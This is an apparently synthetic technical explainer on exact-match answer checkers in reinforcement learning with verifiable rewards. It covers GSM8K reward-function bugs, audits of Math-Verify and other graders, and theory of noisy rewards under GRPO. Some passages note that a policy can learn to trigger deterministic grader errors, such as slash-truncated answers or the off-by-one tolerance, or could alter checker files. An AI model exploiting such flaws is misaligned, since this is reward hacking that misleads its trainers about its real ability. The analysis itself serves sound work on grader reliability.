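# Exact-match answer checkers in reinforcement learning: grader bugs, format dependence and distorted rewards

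## How an answer checker turns a response into a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using a program that determines whether a response earns a reward. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a learned model of human preferences instead. In RLVR, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a question. The program checks each one, and the training algorithm makes the responses that scored well more likely. For programming tasks, the program usually runs a set of unit tests. For mathematics, it is usually an answer checker, which extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the one in an answer key.

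*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in answer checkers, traces the name RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1. The survey also shows that the public evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, few of the policies exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

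### The four steps

Take a question whose answer is 1,250, and a response that reasons for two hundred words and ends "The total is `\boxed{1,250}`."

The first step is *extraction*. The part of the checker called the extractor searches for an answer marker, which shows where the answer is. Here the marker is `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around its contents. Other checkers look for four hash signs or a pair of answer tags. The extractor returns `1,250` and discards the two hundred words of reasoning, which do not affect the reward. *Normalisation* then removes differences in how an answer is written that should not matter, in this case the comma, and leaves `1250`. *Comparison* checks that string against the reference answer, the stored answer that the checker treats as correct. The *reward* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

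Libraries often keep these steps in separate functions. For example, NVIDIA's documentation page *nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* lists functions for finding the last boxed expression, removing the box, normalising the answer and computing the score, along with two alternative functions for testing correctness.

Every step involves choices that have little to do with mathematics, such as which answer to extract when a response marks two. The rule-based checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracts the last boxed answer. The checker in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* extracts the answer in the first pair of answer tags. If a model marks a wrong answer and then a corrected one, it gets credit for the correction under a last-match rule but not under a first-match rule.

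A checker produces a **false negative** when it gives a correct answer reward 0, and a **false positive** when it gives a wrong answer reward 1. If $r^*$ is the reward the designer intends and $r$ is the reward the checker gives, the false negative rate is $P(r=0 \mid r^*=1)$ and the false positive rate is $P(r=1 \mid r^*=0)$. The first is a fraction of correct answers and the second a fraction of wrong answers, so the two rates need not sum to any fixed value. Gupta and Joshi point out that the intended reward is itself a choice. Usually, the designer intends to reward a correct final answer. A designer who also wants valid reasoning would count a correct answer reached by faulty steps as a false positive, which no answer checker can detect.

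### From the reward to the update

A 1 or a 0 does not yet determine how the policy should change. DeepSeek-R1's training paired these rewards with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against its siblings. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, the checker assigns them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each response gets an advantage. DeepSeek-AI (2024), in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, gives the formula:

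$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the response up and a negative one pushes it down. A clipping rule limits how much the training objective can improve from changing these probabilities in one round of updates, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

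With rewards of 1 and 0 the formula simplifies. If the checker accepts a share $p$ of the group, each accepted response has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each rejected one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of eight with two accepted responses, those two get about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. Rare successes therefore get a large push. When all eight receive the same reward, the numerator is zero for every one of them and the group teaches the policy nothing. (The standard deviation is zero as well, and Gupta and Joshi write the formula with a small constant in the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero.)

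If the checker wrongly rejects one of the two correct responses, the share accepted drops to one in eight. The accepted response gets +2.65, and the rejected one falls from +1.73 to −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers. The update then makes a correct solution less likely. The effect over a whole training run depends on the kind of error.

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so it reinforces the algebra that solved the problem no more than the punctuation after the last digit. It cannot distinguish what made the answer right from what made the checker accept it, so, as Gupta and Joshi observe, it amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

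### The GSM8K reward function, traced by hand

GSM8K is a dataset of grade-school word problems whose worked solutions end with four hash signs and a number. The open-source training library verl has a reward function for GSM8K that other libraries have copied. The copy in Oumi, which is also open source, is short enough to work through by hand.

The function has two modes. *Strict* mode searches for four hash signs and a space, followed by an optional minus sign and an unbroken run of digits, full stops and commas. It takes the last match and deletes any commas and dollar signs. *Flexible* mode ignores the marker and takes the last run of digits, full stops and commas anywhere in the text, skipping any full stop that stands alone. In both modes, the result is then tested with `answer == ground_truth`, which compares two Python strings character by character without converting either to a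 number. The reference answer contains no commas because the data script deletes them before storing it, as shown by the copy in Huawei Cloud's *VeRL Data Processing Sample Script* (2025).

Here is what the code does with five endings, each of which states the right answer.

| End of the response | Reference | Strict mode | Flexible mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `#### 72` | `72` | extracts `72`, reward 1 | extracts `72`, reward 1 |
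| `#### 72.` | `72` | extracts `72.`, reward 0 | extracts `72.`, reward 0 |
| `#### $72` | `72` | extracts nothing, reward 0 | extracts `72`, reward 1 |
| `#### 1,250.00` | `1250` | extracts `1250.00`, reward 0 | extracts `1,250.00`, reward 0 |
| `he pays 3 dollars every 7 days` | `3` | extracts nothing, reward 0 | extracts `7`, reward 0 |

One of the five endings passes in strict mode. `#### 72.` receives no reward because the pattern allows full stops for decimals, so it captures `72.` instead of `72`.

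The function includes a step to delete dollar signs, but the step has no effect because the pattern cannot capture a dollar sign. Whoever wrote the line presumably meant `#### $72` to pass.

The name "flexible" is also slightly misleading. Only strict mode deletes commas, so a correct `#### 1,250` earns 1 in strict mode and 0 in flexible mode. Flexible mode skips a lone full stop but not a lone comma, so if a response ends "he pays 3 dollars, as agreed", it extracts `,` as the answer.

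Both modes can also produce false positives. Strict mode stops parsing at a slash, so a model that answers `#### 72/5` to a question whose answer is 72 gets full credit. In flexible mode, "he pays 3 dollars every 7 days" earns a reward of 1 if the reference answer is 7.

All of these errors are deterministic. The checker always gives the same ending the same verdict, so a policy can learn to avoid or trigger the errors, which it could not do if they were random.

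The traces apply to this version of the function with its default settings. XTuner, another training library, has a nearly identical function that first cuts the response down to its last 300 characters, since pattern matching on long texts is slow. This shortcut, described in a code comment as "a safe approximation", is safe for a model that stops after its answer. But a model that writes `#### 72` and then checks its work in a long paragraph scores 1 in Oumi and 0 in XTuner.

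The size of the reward also varies. verl's *Quickstart* describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect or missing one. verl's *GSM8K Example*, in another copy of the documentation, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an incorrect one and 0 if the extractor finds no answer. Under the second scheme, `#### 72.` would earn 0.1 because the extractor finds an answer but it doesn't match, and `#### $72` would earn 0 because the extractor finds none. Two experiments that report using "the GSM8K reward" may therefore have used different rewards.

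### Three ways to compare two answers

Word problems with whole-number answers are the easy case for string equality. A harder one comes from an appendix in which Cai and colleagues print examples of checker errors on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. A pirate searches seven islands, each with a 1/5 chance of holding treasure. What is the probability that exactly four of them do? There are 35 ways to choose the four islands, so the answer is

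$$35 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^4 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^3 = \frac{448}{15625} = 0.028672$$

The decimal is exact. The reference answer is the fraction, and the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, put the decimal in its box.

String equality rejects a decimal answer when the reference is the equivalent fraction. More thorough normalisation of the usual kind would not help, because deleting commas and spaces does not convert a decimal to a fraction.

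*Numeric tolerance* converts both sides to decimals and accepts them if the gap is small enough. It passes this answer at any threshold, but the threshold is hard to choose. Had the model rounded to 0.0287, the gap would be 0.000028, which passes a tolerance of one ten-thousandth and fails a tolerance of one millionth. Neither tolerance reflects whether the question permits rounding. A relative tolerance can accept a wrong integer when the reference is large. One part in ten thousand is enough to accept 10,001 for 10,000, and an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found a checker that accepts off-by-one answers once the reference reaches that size. Numeric comparison also can't be applied directly to an answer such as $x^2+1$, which is not a number.

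*Symbolic comparison* parses both sides into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equivalent. Math-Verify, an open-source library that works this way, accepted the decimal. But a symbolic checker can only compare what its parser can read, and it can mark correct answers wrong. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example from the CN_K12 dataset in which both Math-Verify and a second program, Prime Verifier, rejected a response that was mathematically equivalent to the reference.

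Cai and colleagues describe their rule-based checker as one that parses numbers and fractions and tests them for equality. Such a checker should accept 0.028672 for 448/15625 in the seven-islands case, but the appendix records a rejection and labels the checker "exact-match". The description and the example may come from different versions of the code. Either way, running a checker gives stronger evidence of what it does than a paper's description of it.

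A model verifier, which is a language model acting as judge, also wrongly rejected the decimal. Another problem in the same appendix asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to −100, which is −50. The response miscopied the question and then repeatedly printed empty boxes. The model verifier wrongly accepted this response, while the exact-match rule and Math-Verify both rejected it.

### Where errors enter

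The *reference answer* can be wrong, or it can be one of several right answers. If it is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response and rewards any response that repeats the mistake, no matter how well it parses them.

The *extractor* can miss the answer or pick up something else. Most of the GSM8K failures above begin there.

The *comparison* can fail to recognise two equal answers, as with the fraction and the decimal. It can also treat different answers as equal, often because of normalisation. A string comparison in PyTorch's checker deletes commas, which correctly turns `1,250` into `1250` but also turns the coordinates `(1,23)` and `(12,3)` into `(123)`. It deletes commas before it searches for `\,`, the LaTeX code for a thin space, so `1\,250` becomes `1\250` and does not match `1250`.

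A crash or timeout can also change the reward. PyTorch's checker uses Math-Verify when it is installed and falls back on that string comparison when it isn't. It also falls back if Math-Verify raises an error, which the code catches without logging. The answer 0.028672 can therefore be marked right on a machine where the library works and wrong on one where it is missing or fails, with nothing in the log to explain why. XTuner by default allows 30 seconds for reward functions that it calls over a network. Someone has to decide how to score a response whose check times out, and if they choose 0, a correct answer that is slow to check becomes a false negative.

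Gupta and Joshi give a similar breakdown, but one entry differs. In theirs, a policy with access to the checker's own files or environment can alter them. This is mostly a danger for models that run code, because a model that only writes text for an answer checker has no such access.

### Bugs and format requirements

Some of the zeros in the table are intentional. According to verl's documentation, the model must put its final answer after four hash signs, and a comment in the strict branch of the code reads "this also tests the formatting of the model". Cai and colleagues tell their models in the prompt that the final result "MUST BE within \boxed{}". A response that ignores such an instruction and ends with "he pays 3 dollars" is correct but receives no reward, which makes it an intended false negative under the definition above.

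Without a required marker, the extractor can't reliably locate the answer. In flexible mode, for example, it can pick the wrong number when a response gives the number of dollars and then mentions the number of days. Requiring the marker means rejecting some correct answers that lack it, but that may be acceptable if the answer can be located in the remaining responses.

A workable way to tell a checker bug from an intended format penalty is to ask whether the response followed the instructions. If the model left out the marker, a reward of zero is intended. `#### 72.` has the marker in the right place and the right number after it, so rejecting it for the full stop is a bug. Rejecting `#### $72` is also a bug, and the code contains a line meant to prevent it.

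A format requirement changes what a score measures. A policy can raise its score by solving more problems or by learning to write the marker, and the checker gives the same reward for both. The evaluation behind verl's *Algorithm Baselines*, a page of benchmark results, extracted only answers that followed the four hash signs, and verl's maintainers note there that more flexible extraction might give higher scores.

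### Why these rewards earned trust

Although a full stop can easily make the GSM8K function fail, researchers trusted such rewards because they were comparing them with learned reward models. A learned model scores any text, and a policy under training can find text that scores well without being good. An answer key leaves much less room for that, because the policy has to produce a particular answer. The check also takes little compute and needs no human annotators.

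In its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-AI described using rules to check answers wherever a question allowed it. For mathematics, it required answers in a set format, such as a box, and for programming problems it used a compiler with test cases. It kept a learned reward model for free-form answers and for tasks like creative writing. DeepSeek-AI argued that rule-based validation was more reliable because such validation is "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Gupta and Joshi later qualified that claim. They conclude that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but that rules which test only a stand-in for correctness can accept wrong answers, and that a policy can learn to produce them.

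## Audits of checkers on fixed sets of answers

Tracing a checker's code by hand shows which endings it gets wrong, but not how often it errs. Researchers measure the error rate by running the checker, without training a model, on a large, fixed set of answers whose correctness they already know. Establishing correctness is difficult because any program that could do it reliably would be a better checker than the one under test. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this problem by generating answers that were guaranteed to be correct. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, collected answers from models and had GPT-4o label them.

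### Answers that are correct by construction

Take the reference answer `\frac{1}{2}` and add a full stop, add a newline, or replace `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which prints the same fraction in larger type. The result still means one half. A checker that rejects it has therefore produced a false negative, and nobody needs to adjudicate. The method also works in reverse. Add 1 to a reference answer, and any checker that accepts the result has produced a false positive. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They usually apply it to a model by rewording the model's input, whereas Xin applied it to the grader. (Fuzzing, a related technique, also feeds a program many generated inputs.)

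Xin started from 4,990 distinct reference answers. Most came from GSM8K, MATH and a third dataset, Big-Math, but 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in those datasets. Xin applied 43 transformations in 14 categories, such as whitespace and punctuation, square roots, and unreduced fractions like 12/36 for 1/3. Each check ran in its own process with a limit of five seconds. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers:

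- a string normaliser descended from DeepSeek-Math's code;
- a reference "cascade", which tries an exact string match, then a numeric comparison, then a symbolic one;
- Math-Verify, set to extract LaTeX;
- Math-Verify, set to extract only plain expressions such as `1/2`.

Some rewrites are unfair tests of some checkers. For example, rejecting a boxed answer is not a bug in a string normaliser that was never designed to extract answers from boxes. Xin therefore listed the categories each checker ought to handle, called the list a contract, and scored each checker only on those categories. Xin acknowledges that the list is a judgement call.

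| Checker | Published acceptance | Pairs behind it | Acceptance on all 31,266 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 28,570 | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 31,266 | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 31,266 | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 22,953 | 41.7% |

Xin's main finding is that acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% "on identical inputs", but the inputs differed because the contract removed a different set of pairs for each checker, as the third column shows. Xin reports the results on the removed pairs separately, and the last column adds them back. The spread grows from about 41 points to about 46, so the main finding still holds. However, the string normaliser no longer ranks first, because it had rejected every set and every unreduced fraction, and the contract had excluded both.

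Leaving out the synthetic answers raises the lowest acceptance rate only slightly, to 57.5%. It also moves the cascade ahead of the string normaliser, by 88.3% to 87.8%, although Xin writes that the order of the checkers stays the same.

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Together with their acceptance rates, this implies that about 44% of the pairs passed only under the LaTeX configuration and about 6% passed only under the plain-expression configuration. A paper that reports only that it used Math-Verify omits a setting that can reverse half the verdicts on a test like this one. Xin recommends that papers report the checker's version, extraction settings and runtime.

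### Crashes and rejections

The cascade returned a verdict on 87.3% of the pairs and accepted all of those. It returned no verdict on the rest, including all 2,062 unreduced fractions, and Xin traces these failures to parsing errors.

Counting a crash as a rejection would distort the false positive rate in particular, because a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would score 0%. Xin therefore reports rates both over all inputs and over only those for which the checker returned a verdict. The cascade's acceptance rate is 87.3% over all inputs and 100% over returned verdicts. Xin gives no rate for a category in which a checker returned no verdicts. Crashes and rejections also need different fixes, since a crash points to a fault in the parser and a rejection may point to one in the comparison.

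The published counts suggest that the cascade and the string normaliser fail on nearly the same answers, although Xin argues that they fail from "disjoint causes". The string normaliser accepted about 27,190 pairs in total. It accepted 99.6% of the 27,299 pairs that the cascade judged, which is also about 27,190, so it accepted almost none of the pairs that the cascade could not judge. If the training code scored a crash as 0, the two checkers would give different rewards on about one pair in 300.

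### Full stops, newlines and dollar signs

Hugging Face, which develops Math-Verify, reported in an earlier guide that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed this to LaTeX parsing. Xin investigated which answers made up the other 6% and concluded that parsing was not the main cause. In Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected `\frac{1}{2}.` with a full stop. Xin considers most of these failures easy to fix, because they require better normalisation rather than difficult work on grammar.

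The 93.0% figure depends heavily on what Xin chose to test. Half of all the pairs (15,704) are whitespace and punctuation rewrites. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the set rewrites, but sets account for only 3.8% of the failures because the test contains 25 times fewer of them. Still, the configuration rejected under 3% of all pairs outside the whitespace category, so its weakness on whitespace and punctuation is real, at least as Xin ran it.

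How Xin ran Math-Verify matters, because the library can treat the same expression differently depending on what surrounds it. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the library extracts LaTeX only from inside a mathematical environment, such as a pair of dollar signs or a box. In *Some wrong cases*, a bug report to the library, xiaobanni (2025) showed that Math-Verify rejected `\frac{x}{7}+\frac{2}{7}` as a match for `\frac{x+2}{7}` when both were bare strings, but accepted it once both had dollar signs around them. The maintainer replied that only plain expressions, simple fractions and boxes work without an environment.

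Xin does not explain how the audit passed its strings to the library. The results suggest that it wrapped them in a LaTeX environment, since the LaTeX configuration accepted 99.8% of the square-root rewrites and should have rejected a square root without one. If Xin used single dollar signs, a newline at the end of a string landed inside them, and the documentation lists single dollar signs as an environment for single-line expressions. Some of the newline failures could therefore come from the wrapping. In a real response, the newline would normally come after the closing dollar sign.

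Neither audited configuration is the library's default. Xin labels LaTeX extraction the default, but Hugging Face's documentation says the default uses both kinds of extraction together. Training code can also combine them. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* applies both kinds to the model's answer and only LaTeX extraction to the reference. About 86% of the pairs passed under at least one of Xin's two configurations. Running both extractors together may accept fewer, because by default the library keeps the first match it can parse.

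These failures can still occur in real use. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier*, which wraps the library, has an option to add the dollar signs but leaves it off by default, so bare LaTeX can reach the library. But as Xin points out, a policy doesn't write all 43 kinds of rewrite equally often. A checker that rejects 20% of these rewrites might reject a far smaller share, or a larger one, of a particular model's correct answers.

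### The off-by-one tolerance

Xin's cascade is the source of the off-by-one error mentioned earlier. Its numeric step accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $r$ if the gap between them is at most one part in ten thousand:

$$|a - r| \le 0.0001 \times |r|$$

When the reference answer is 1,000, the checker allows a difference of 0.1, so it rejects 1,001. When the reference is 10,000, it allows a difference of 1, so it accepts 10,001. When the reference is one million, it allows a difference of 100 and accepts about 200 wrong integers.

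In the audit, the cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers whose references were below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose references were 10,000 or more. The other three checkers accepted none of these answers. The cascade's false positive rate across the whole test was 16.0%, but that rate depends more on how many large references Xin included than on the checker.

Xin's cascade is a reference implementation, but AReaL, a reinforcement learning system from inclusionAI, contains the same tolerance. Its grader compares numbers using Python's `isclose` function with a relative tolerance of 1e-4, which is almost the same rule as the formula above. According to a comment in the code, the tolerance has a "significant impact" on results for GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. A few disabled lines below the comment would have compared whole-number references using an absolute tolerance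 of 0.0001, which would reject an answer of 10,001 when the reference is 10,000.

Adapted copies of the grader for Qwen2.5-Math use the same relative tolerance. AgentScope's `trinity.common.rewards.qwen25_eval` module, from another training framework, also includes a Qwen2.5 grader with a `numeric_equal` function, but its documentation does not give the tolerance.

The bug probably does limited damage, because a policy has to get within 0.01% of the right answer to earn the undeserved reward, and that usually means solving most of the problem. The bug matters more for counting problems with large answers, where off-by-one errors are common and the checker would never penalize them.

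A tighter tolerance also rejects some reasonable rounding. In a bug report, xiaobanni suggested that Math-Verify should accept `\frac{100}{3}` for a reference of 33.3. The maintainer considered inferring the permitted error from the number of decimals in the reference, but decided against it because it could create false positives. The same report included a false positive unrelated to tolerance, in which Math-Verify read the mixed number 2½ as 2 × ½ and so accepted 1 as correct. The maintainer fixed this error.

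### Answers that models wrote

Huang and colleagues tested checkers on real responses. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training datasets and collected answers from two conventional Qwen2.5 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. This gave them 8,000 examples. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference. Two people labelled 1,000 examples, including some from a general-science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

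The prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, with an instruction that GPT-4o need not solve the question. The audit therefore mainly tests the comparison step. A wrong reference answer doesn't count as an error, and an answer that the extractor missed might not either.

Huang and colleagues report precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, which is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Recall is 1 minus the false negative rate. On the answers of the larger DeepSeek model, a 32-billion-parameter one, every checker had a precision of at least 0.99 on all four mathematical datasets. Recall varied a good deal more:

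| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Huang and colleagues give the average recall of rule-based checkers as 86%, meaning that they reject 14% of correct answers. That figure matches only the average for the verl library's MATH checker, which compares strings. Qwen-Math and Math-Verify, which parse LaTeX, average 92% and 93%, so a lab that uses a symbolic checker on mathematics should expect about half the quoted error rate.

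All three checkers do badly outside mathematics. On the general-science questions from WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance, even the best of the three rejects 42% of correct answers.

Huang and colleagues print examples of rejected answers that equal the reference but are written in a different form. One question asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an $n$-sided polygon cross, given that no three meet at one point. The reference is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners, and the model wrote the same quantity as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. Another question asks for an angle, and the model answered 45° where the reference had $\pi/4$. Deleting spaces and full stops would not make either answer match. Xin's audit suggests that checkers mostly need better string cleaning, but these examples suggest that some of the remaining errors come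 from failing to recognize mathematically equivalent answers.

Math-Verify's recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. It averaged about 0.92 for the two DeepSeek models and was higher for the weaker Qwen2.5 models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to questions that only strong models solve, whose answers tend to be complicated and hard to match. If they are right, a checker could get worse during training even if its code stayed the same, because the policy starts to solve questions that the checker can't grade. However, the evidence for a trend is weak because it comes from only four models. The two strong ones also reason and write differently from the others, so style could account for part of the difference in recall.

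Huang and colleagues measured this near-perfect precision on answers from models they had not trained against the three checkers. It shows that ordinary mistakes rarely pass, but a policy trained against a checker might still find one that does.

### Shares of all, correct and rejected answers

Published error rates for checkers look further apart than they are because they use different denominators. If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and every wrong one, its errors will make up a larger share of 1,000 responses from a strong model than of 1,000 from a weak one, because the strong model gives more correct answers.

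| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 800 | 200 |
| Correct responses rejected | 80 | 20 |
| As a share of all responses | 8% | 2% |
| As a share of correct responses | 10% | 10% |
| As a share of rejected responses | 28.6% | 2.4% |

The checker is the same in both columns. Correct answers that it rejects, as a share of all responses, are the amount by which it understates the model's accuracy. As a share of correct responses, they give the false negative rate, which is the measure used in the theory of noisy rewards. As a share of rejected responses, they show how much a re-check of the rejections could recover. This last share rises with the model's accuracy because a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for the checker to reject.

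In real data, a checker's false negative rate and the share of its rejected answers that are correct can give opposite rankings of how hard two datasets are to check. Huang and colleagues ran a random judge as a baseline on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The judge's precision, which approximates the share of those answers that are correct, was 0.24 on MATH and 0.18 on Skywork-OR1. Yet Math-Verify's false negative rate was much lower on MATH, at about 5% against 12% on Skywork-OR1.

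Mixing up the denominators leads to bad comparisons. Gupta and Joshi list a false negative rate of 10.4% for a rule-based checker on MATH-500 close to a finding from *TinyV* that 38.5% of rejected answers were correct. These figures could both be true of one checker, because the first is a share of correct answers and the second is a share of rejected answers. Xin calls the audit's measurement a lower bound on "false-negative rates near 38%" on real model outputs. If that 38% is the *TinyV* figure, as seems likely, it is not a false negative rate. In any case, the measurement is not a lower bound on 38%, because the plain-expression configuration rejected 46% of the rewrites in its own contract.

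Precision can be misread in a similar way. A precision of 0.99 means that 1% of the answers the checker accepts are wrong, not that it accepts 1% of wrong answers. In the strong model's column, the checker accepts 720 correct responses. If it also accepted 7 of the 200 wrong responses, its precision would be 0.99, but its false positive rate would be 3.5%.

These rates are averages over questions, and errors are more common on some questions than others. If the reference is $\pi/4$ and a policy tends to answer in degrees, the checker will reject most of its correct responses to that question but perhaps none to the next question. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same question, where 0 would mean the failures were unrelated, although they note that shared difficulty may explain part of it. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing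 from a question if the checker rejects every correct response to it, even if the average false negative rate is low.

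## What theory predicts when the reward is sometimes wrong

If four of the eight responses in a group are correct and the checker is perfect, GRPO's formula gives each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the checker instead rejects two of the correct responses, the two it accepts get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update then pushes the two rejected correct answers down as hard as the four wrong ones.

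The four correct responses still have a higher mean advantage (+0.58) than the four wrong ones (−0.58), but the gap has shrunk from 2 to about 1.15. This should slow learning without reversing it.

If only one of a group's eight responses is correct and the checker rejects it, all the rewards are equal and the group produces no update. With a false negative rate of 10% and independent errors, the update is lost in one in ten of these groups, but in only one in 10,000 groups with four correct responses. The loss therefore falls mostly on hard questions. Errors can also create an update where a perfect checker would cause none. If all eight responses are wrong and the checker accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

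### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose the errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Write $\alpha$ for the false positive rate and $\beta$ for the false negative rate. A wrong response then earns $\alpha$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\beta$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \alpha + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\alpha-\beta$$

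For example, if $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, then $J$ is 0.7. A wrong response earns 0.1 on average and a correct one earns 0.8.

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share $c$ of the group is correct, that mean is $\alpha + Jc$ in expectation, which leaves each response with

$$(\alpha + J r^*) - (\alpha + Jc) = J\,(r^* - c)$$

The constant $\alpha$ drops out because right and wrong responses both receive it, leaving the perfect checker's signal multiplied by $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. $J$ is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

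Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. They follow $w$, the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly. In the simplest version of their model it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, the policy only drifts, and below zero, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive $J$ changes how fast training converges but not where it ends up. Their code-generation runs with randomly flipped rewards changed direction at $J = 0$, as the model predicts.

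The equation describes one question at a time, so $J$ can be negative for some questions even if it averages 0.9 over the dataset. If a question's reference answer is wrong, $J$ is negative for that question, and the equation predicts that the policy will learn the wrong answer.

The model makes several simplifying assumptions:

- It treats each question as a separate choice among a few recurring ways of answering, so nothing learned on one question carries over to another.
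- It assumes updates small enough that GRPO's clipping rule hardly matters.
- It describes average behaviour, while real groups add random fluctuations that shrink with the square root of the group size.
- The policy must already solve the question some of the time, because a policy that never samples a correct answer has nothing to reinforce.

The prediction that random errors leave final accuracy unchanged also assumes unlimited training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that these errors lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, or when a penalty keeps the policy near its reference model.

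### Dividing by the standard deviation

Multiplication by $J$ is exact for algorithms that only subtract the mean. GRPO also divides by $\sigma$, which itself depends on the checker's errors, so the average gap between a correct and a wrong response is $J/\sigma$. The table applies this formula to a perfect checker and to two faulty ones, both with $J = 0.5$.

| Share of responses correct | Perfect checker | Rejects half of correct answers | Accepts half of wrong answers |
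|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.29 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.01 | 2.29 |

Without the division, the gap would be 1 for the perfect checker and 0.5 for both faulty ones in every row. With the division, false positives do more damage than false negatives while the policy is weak, and less once it is strong. This may explain a result that Gupta and Joshi highlight in the code-generation runs, where false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. The model in those runs scored only 20.8% even with clean rewards, which puts it near the top row.

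The division also undermines a rule of thumb from Rad and colleagues, that training with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps. Integrating their equation for a checker that rejects half of all correct answers shows that going from 50% wrong answers to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect checker, and going from 50% to 1% takes about 5.5 times as long. This is because, in their formulas for late training, the share of wrong answers falls as $1/t^2$ under a perfect checker or one with only false positives, but only as $1/t$ once there are any false negatives. When a policy is nearly always right, a perfect checker rejects only the rare wrong answers, whereas a checker with false negatives also rejects correct ones, which outnumber them.

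*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares the theory with naturally occurring errors in unit tests. The tests let some wrong programs pass but still distinguish right from wrong on average, so $J$ is positive. The theory predicts that wrong programs will not become more common during training and will eventually disappear. Training did not amplify them in any of the three model families, but the share of false positives declined in only one family and stayed flat in the other two, even in a continuation at twice the length. These results support the first prediction better than the second.

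### Correcting the reward when the error rates are known

If the error rates are known, the formula for expected reward can be inverted to estimate the true reward from the observed one. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

Their *backward* correction replaces the reward with an unbiased estimate of the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct response then averages exactly 1 and a wrong one exactly 0. The method needs both error rates, and since it divides by $J$, it magnifies random variation when $J$ is small.

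The *forward* correction needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies each response's contribution to the update by $\beta$ if the checker accepted the response and by $\beta - 1$ if it didn't. With the same rates, those weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Correct responses then get an average weight of zero, and wrong ones get −0.7, or $-J$. Lowering the probability of wrong responses raises the probability of correct ones, so the expected update has the same direction as with a perfect checker.

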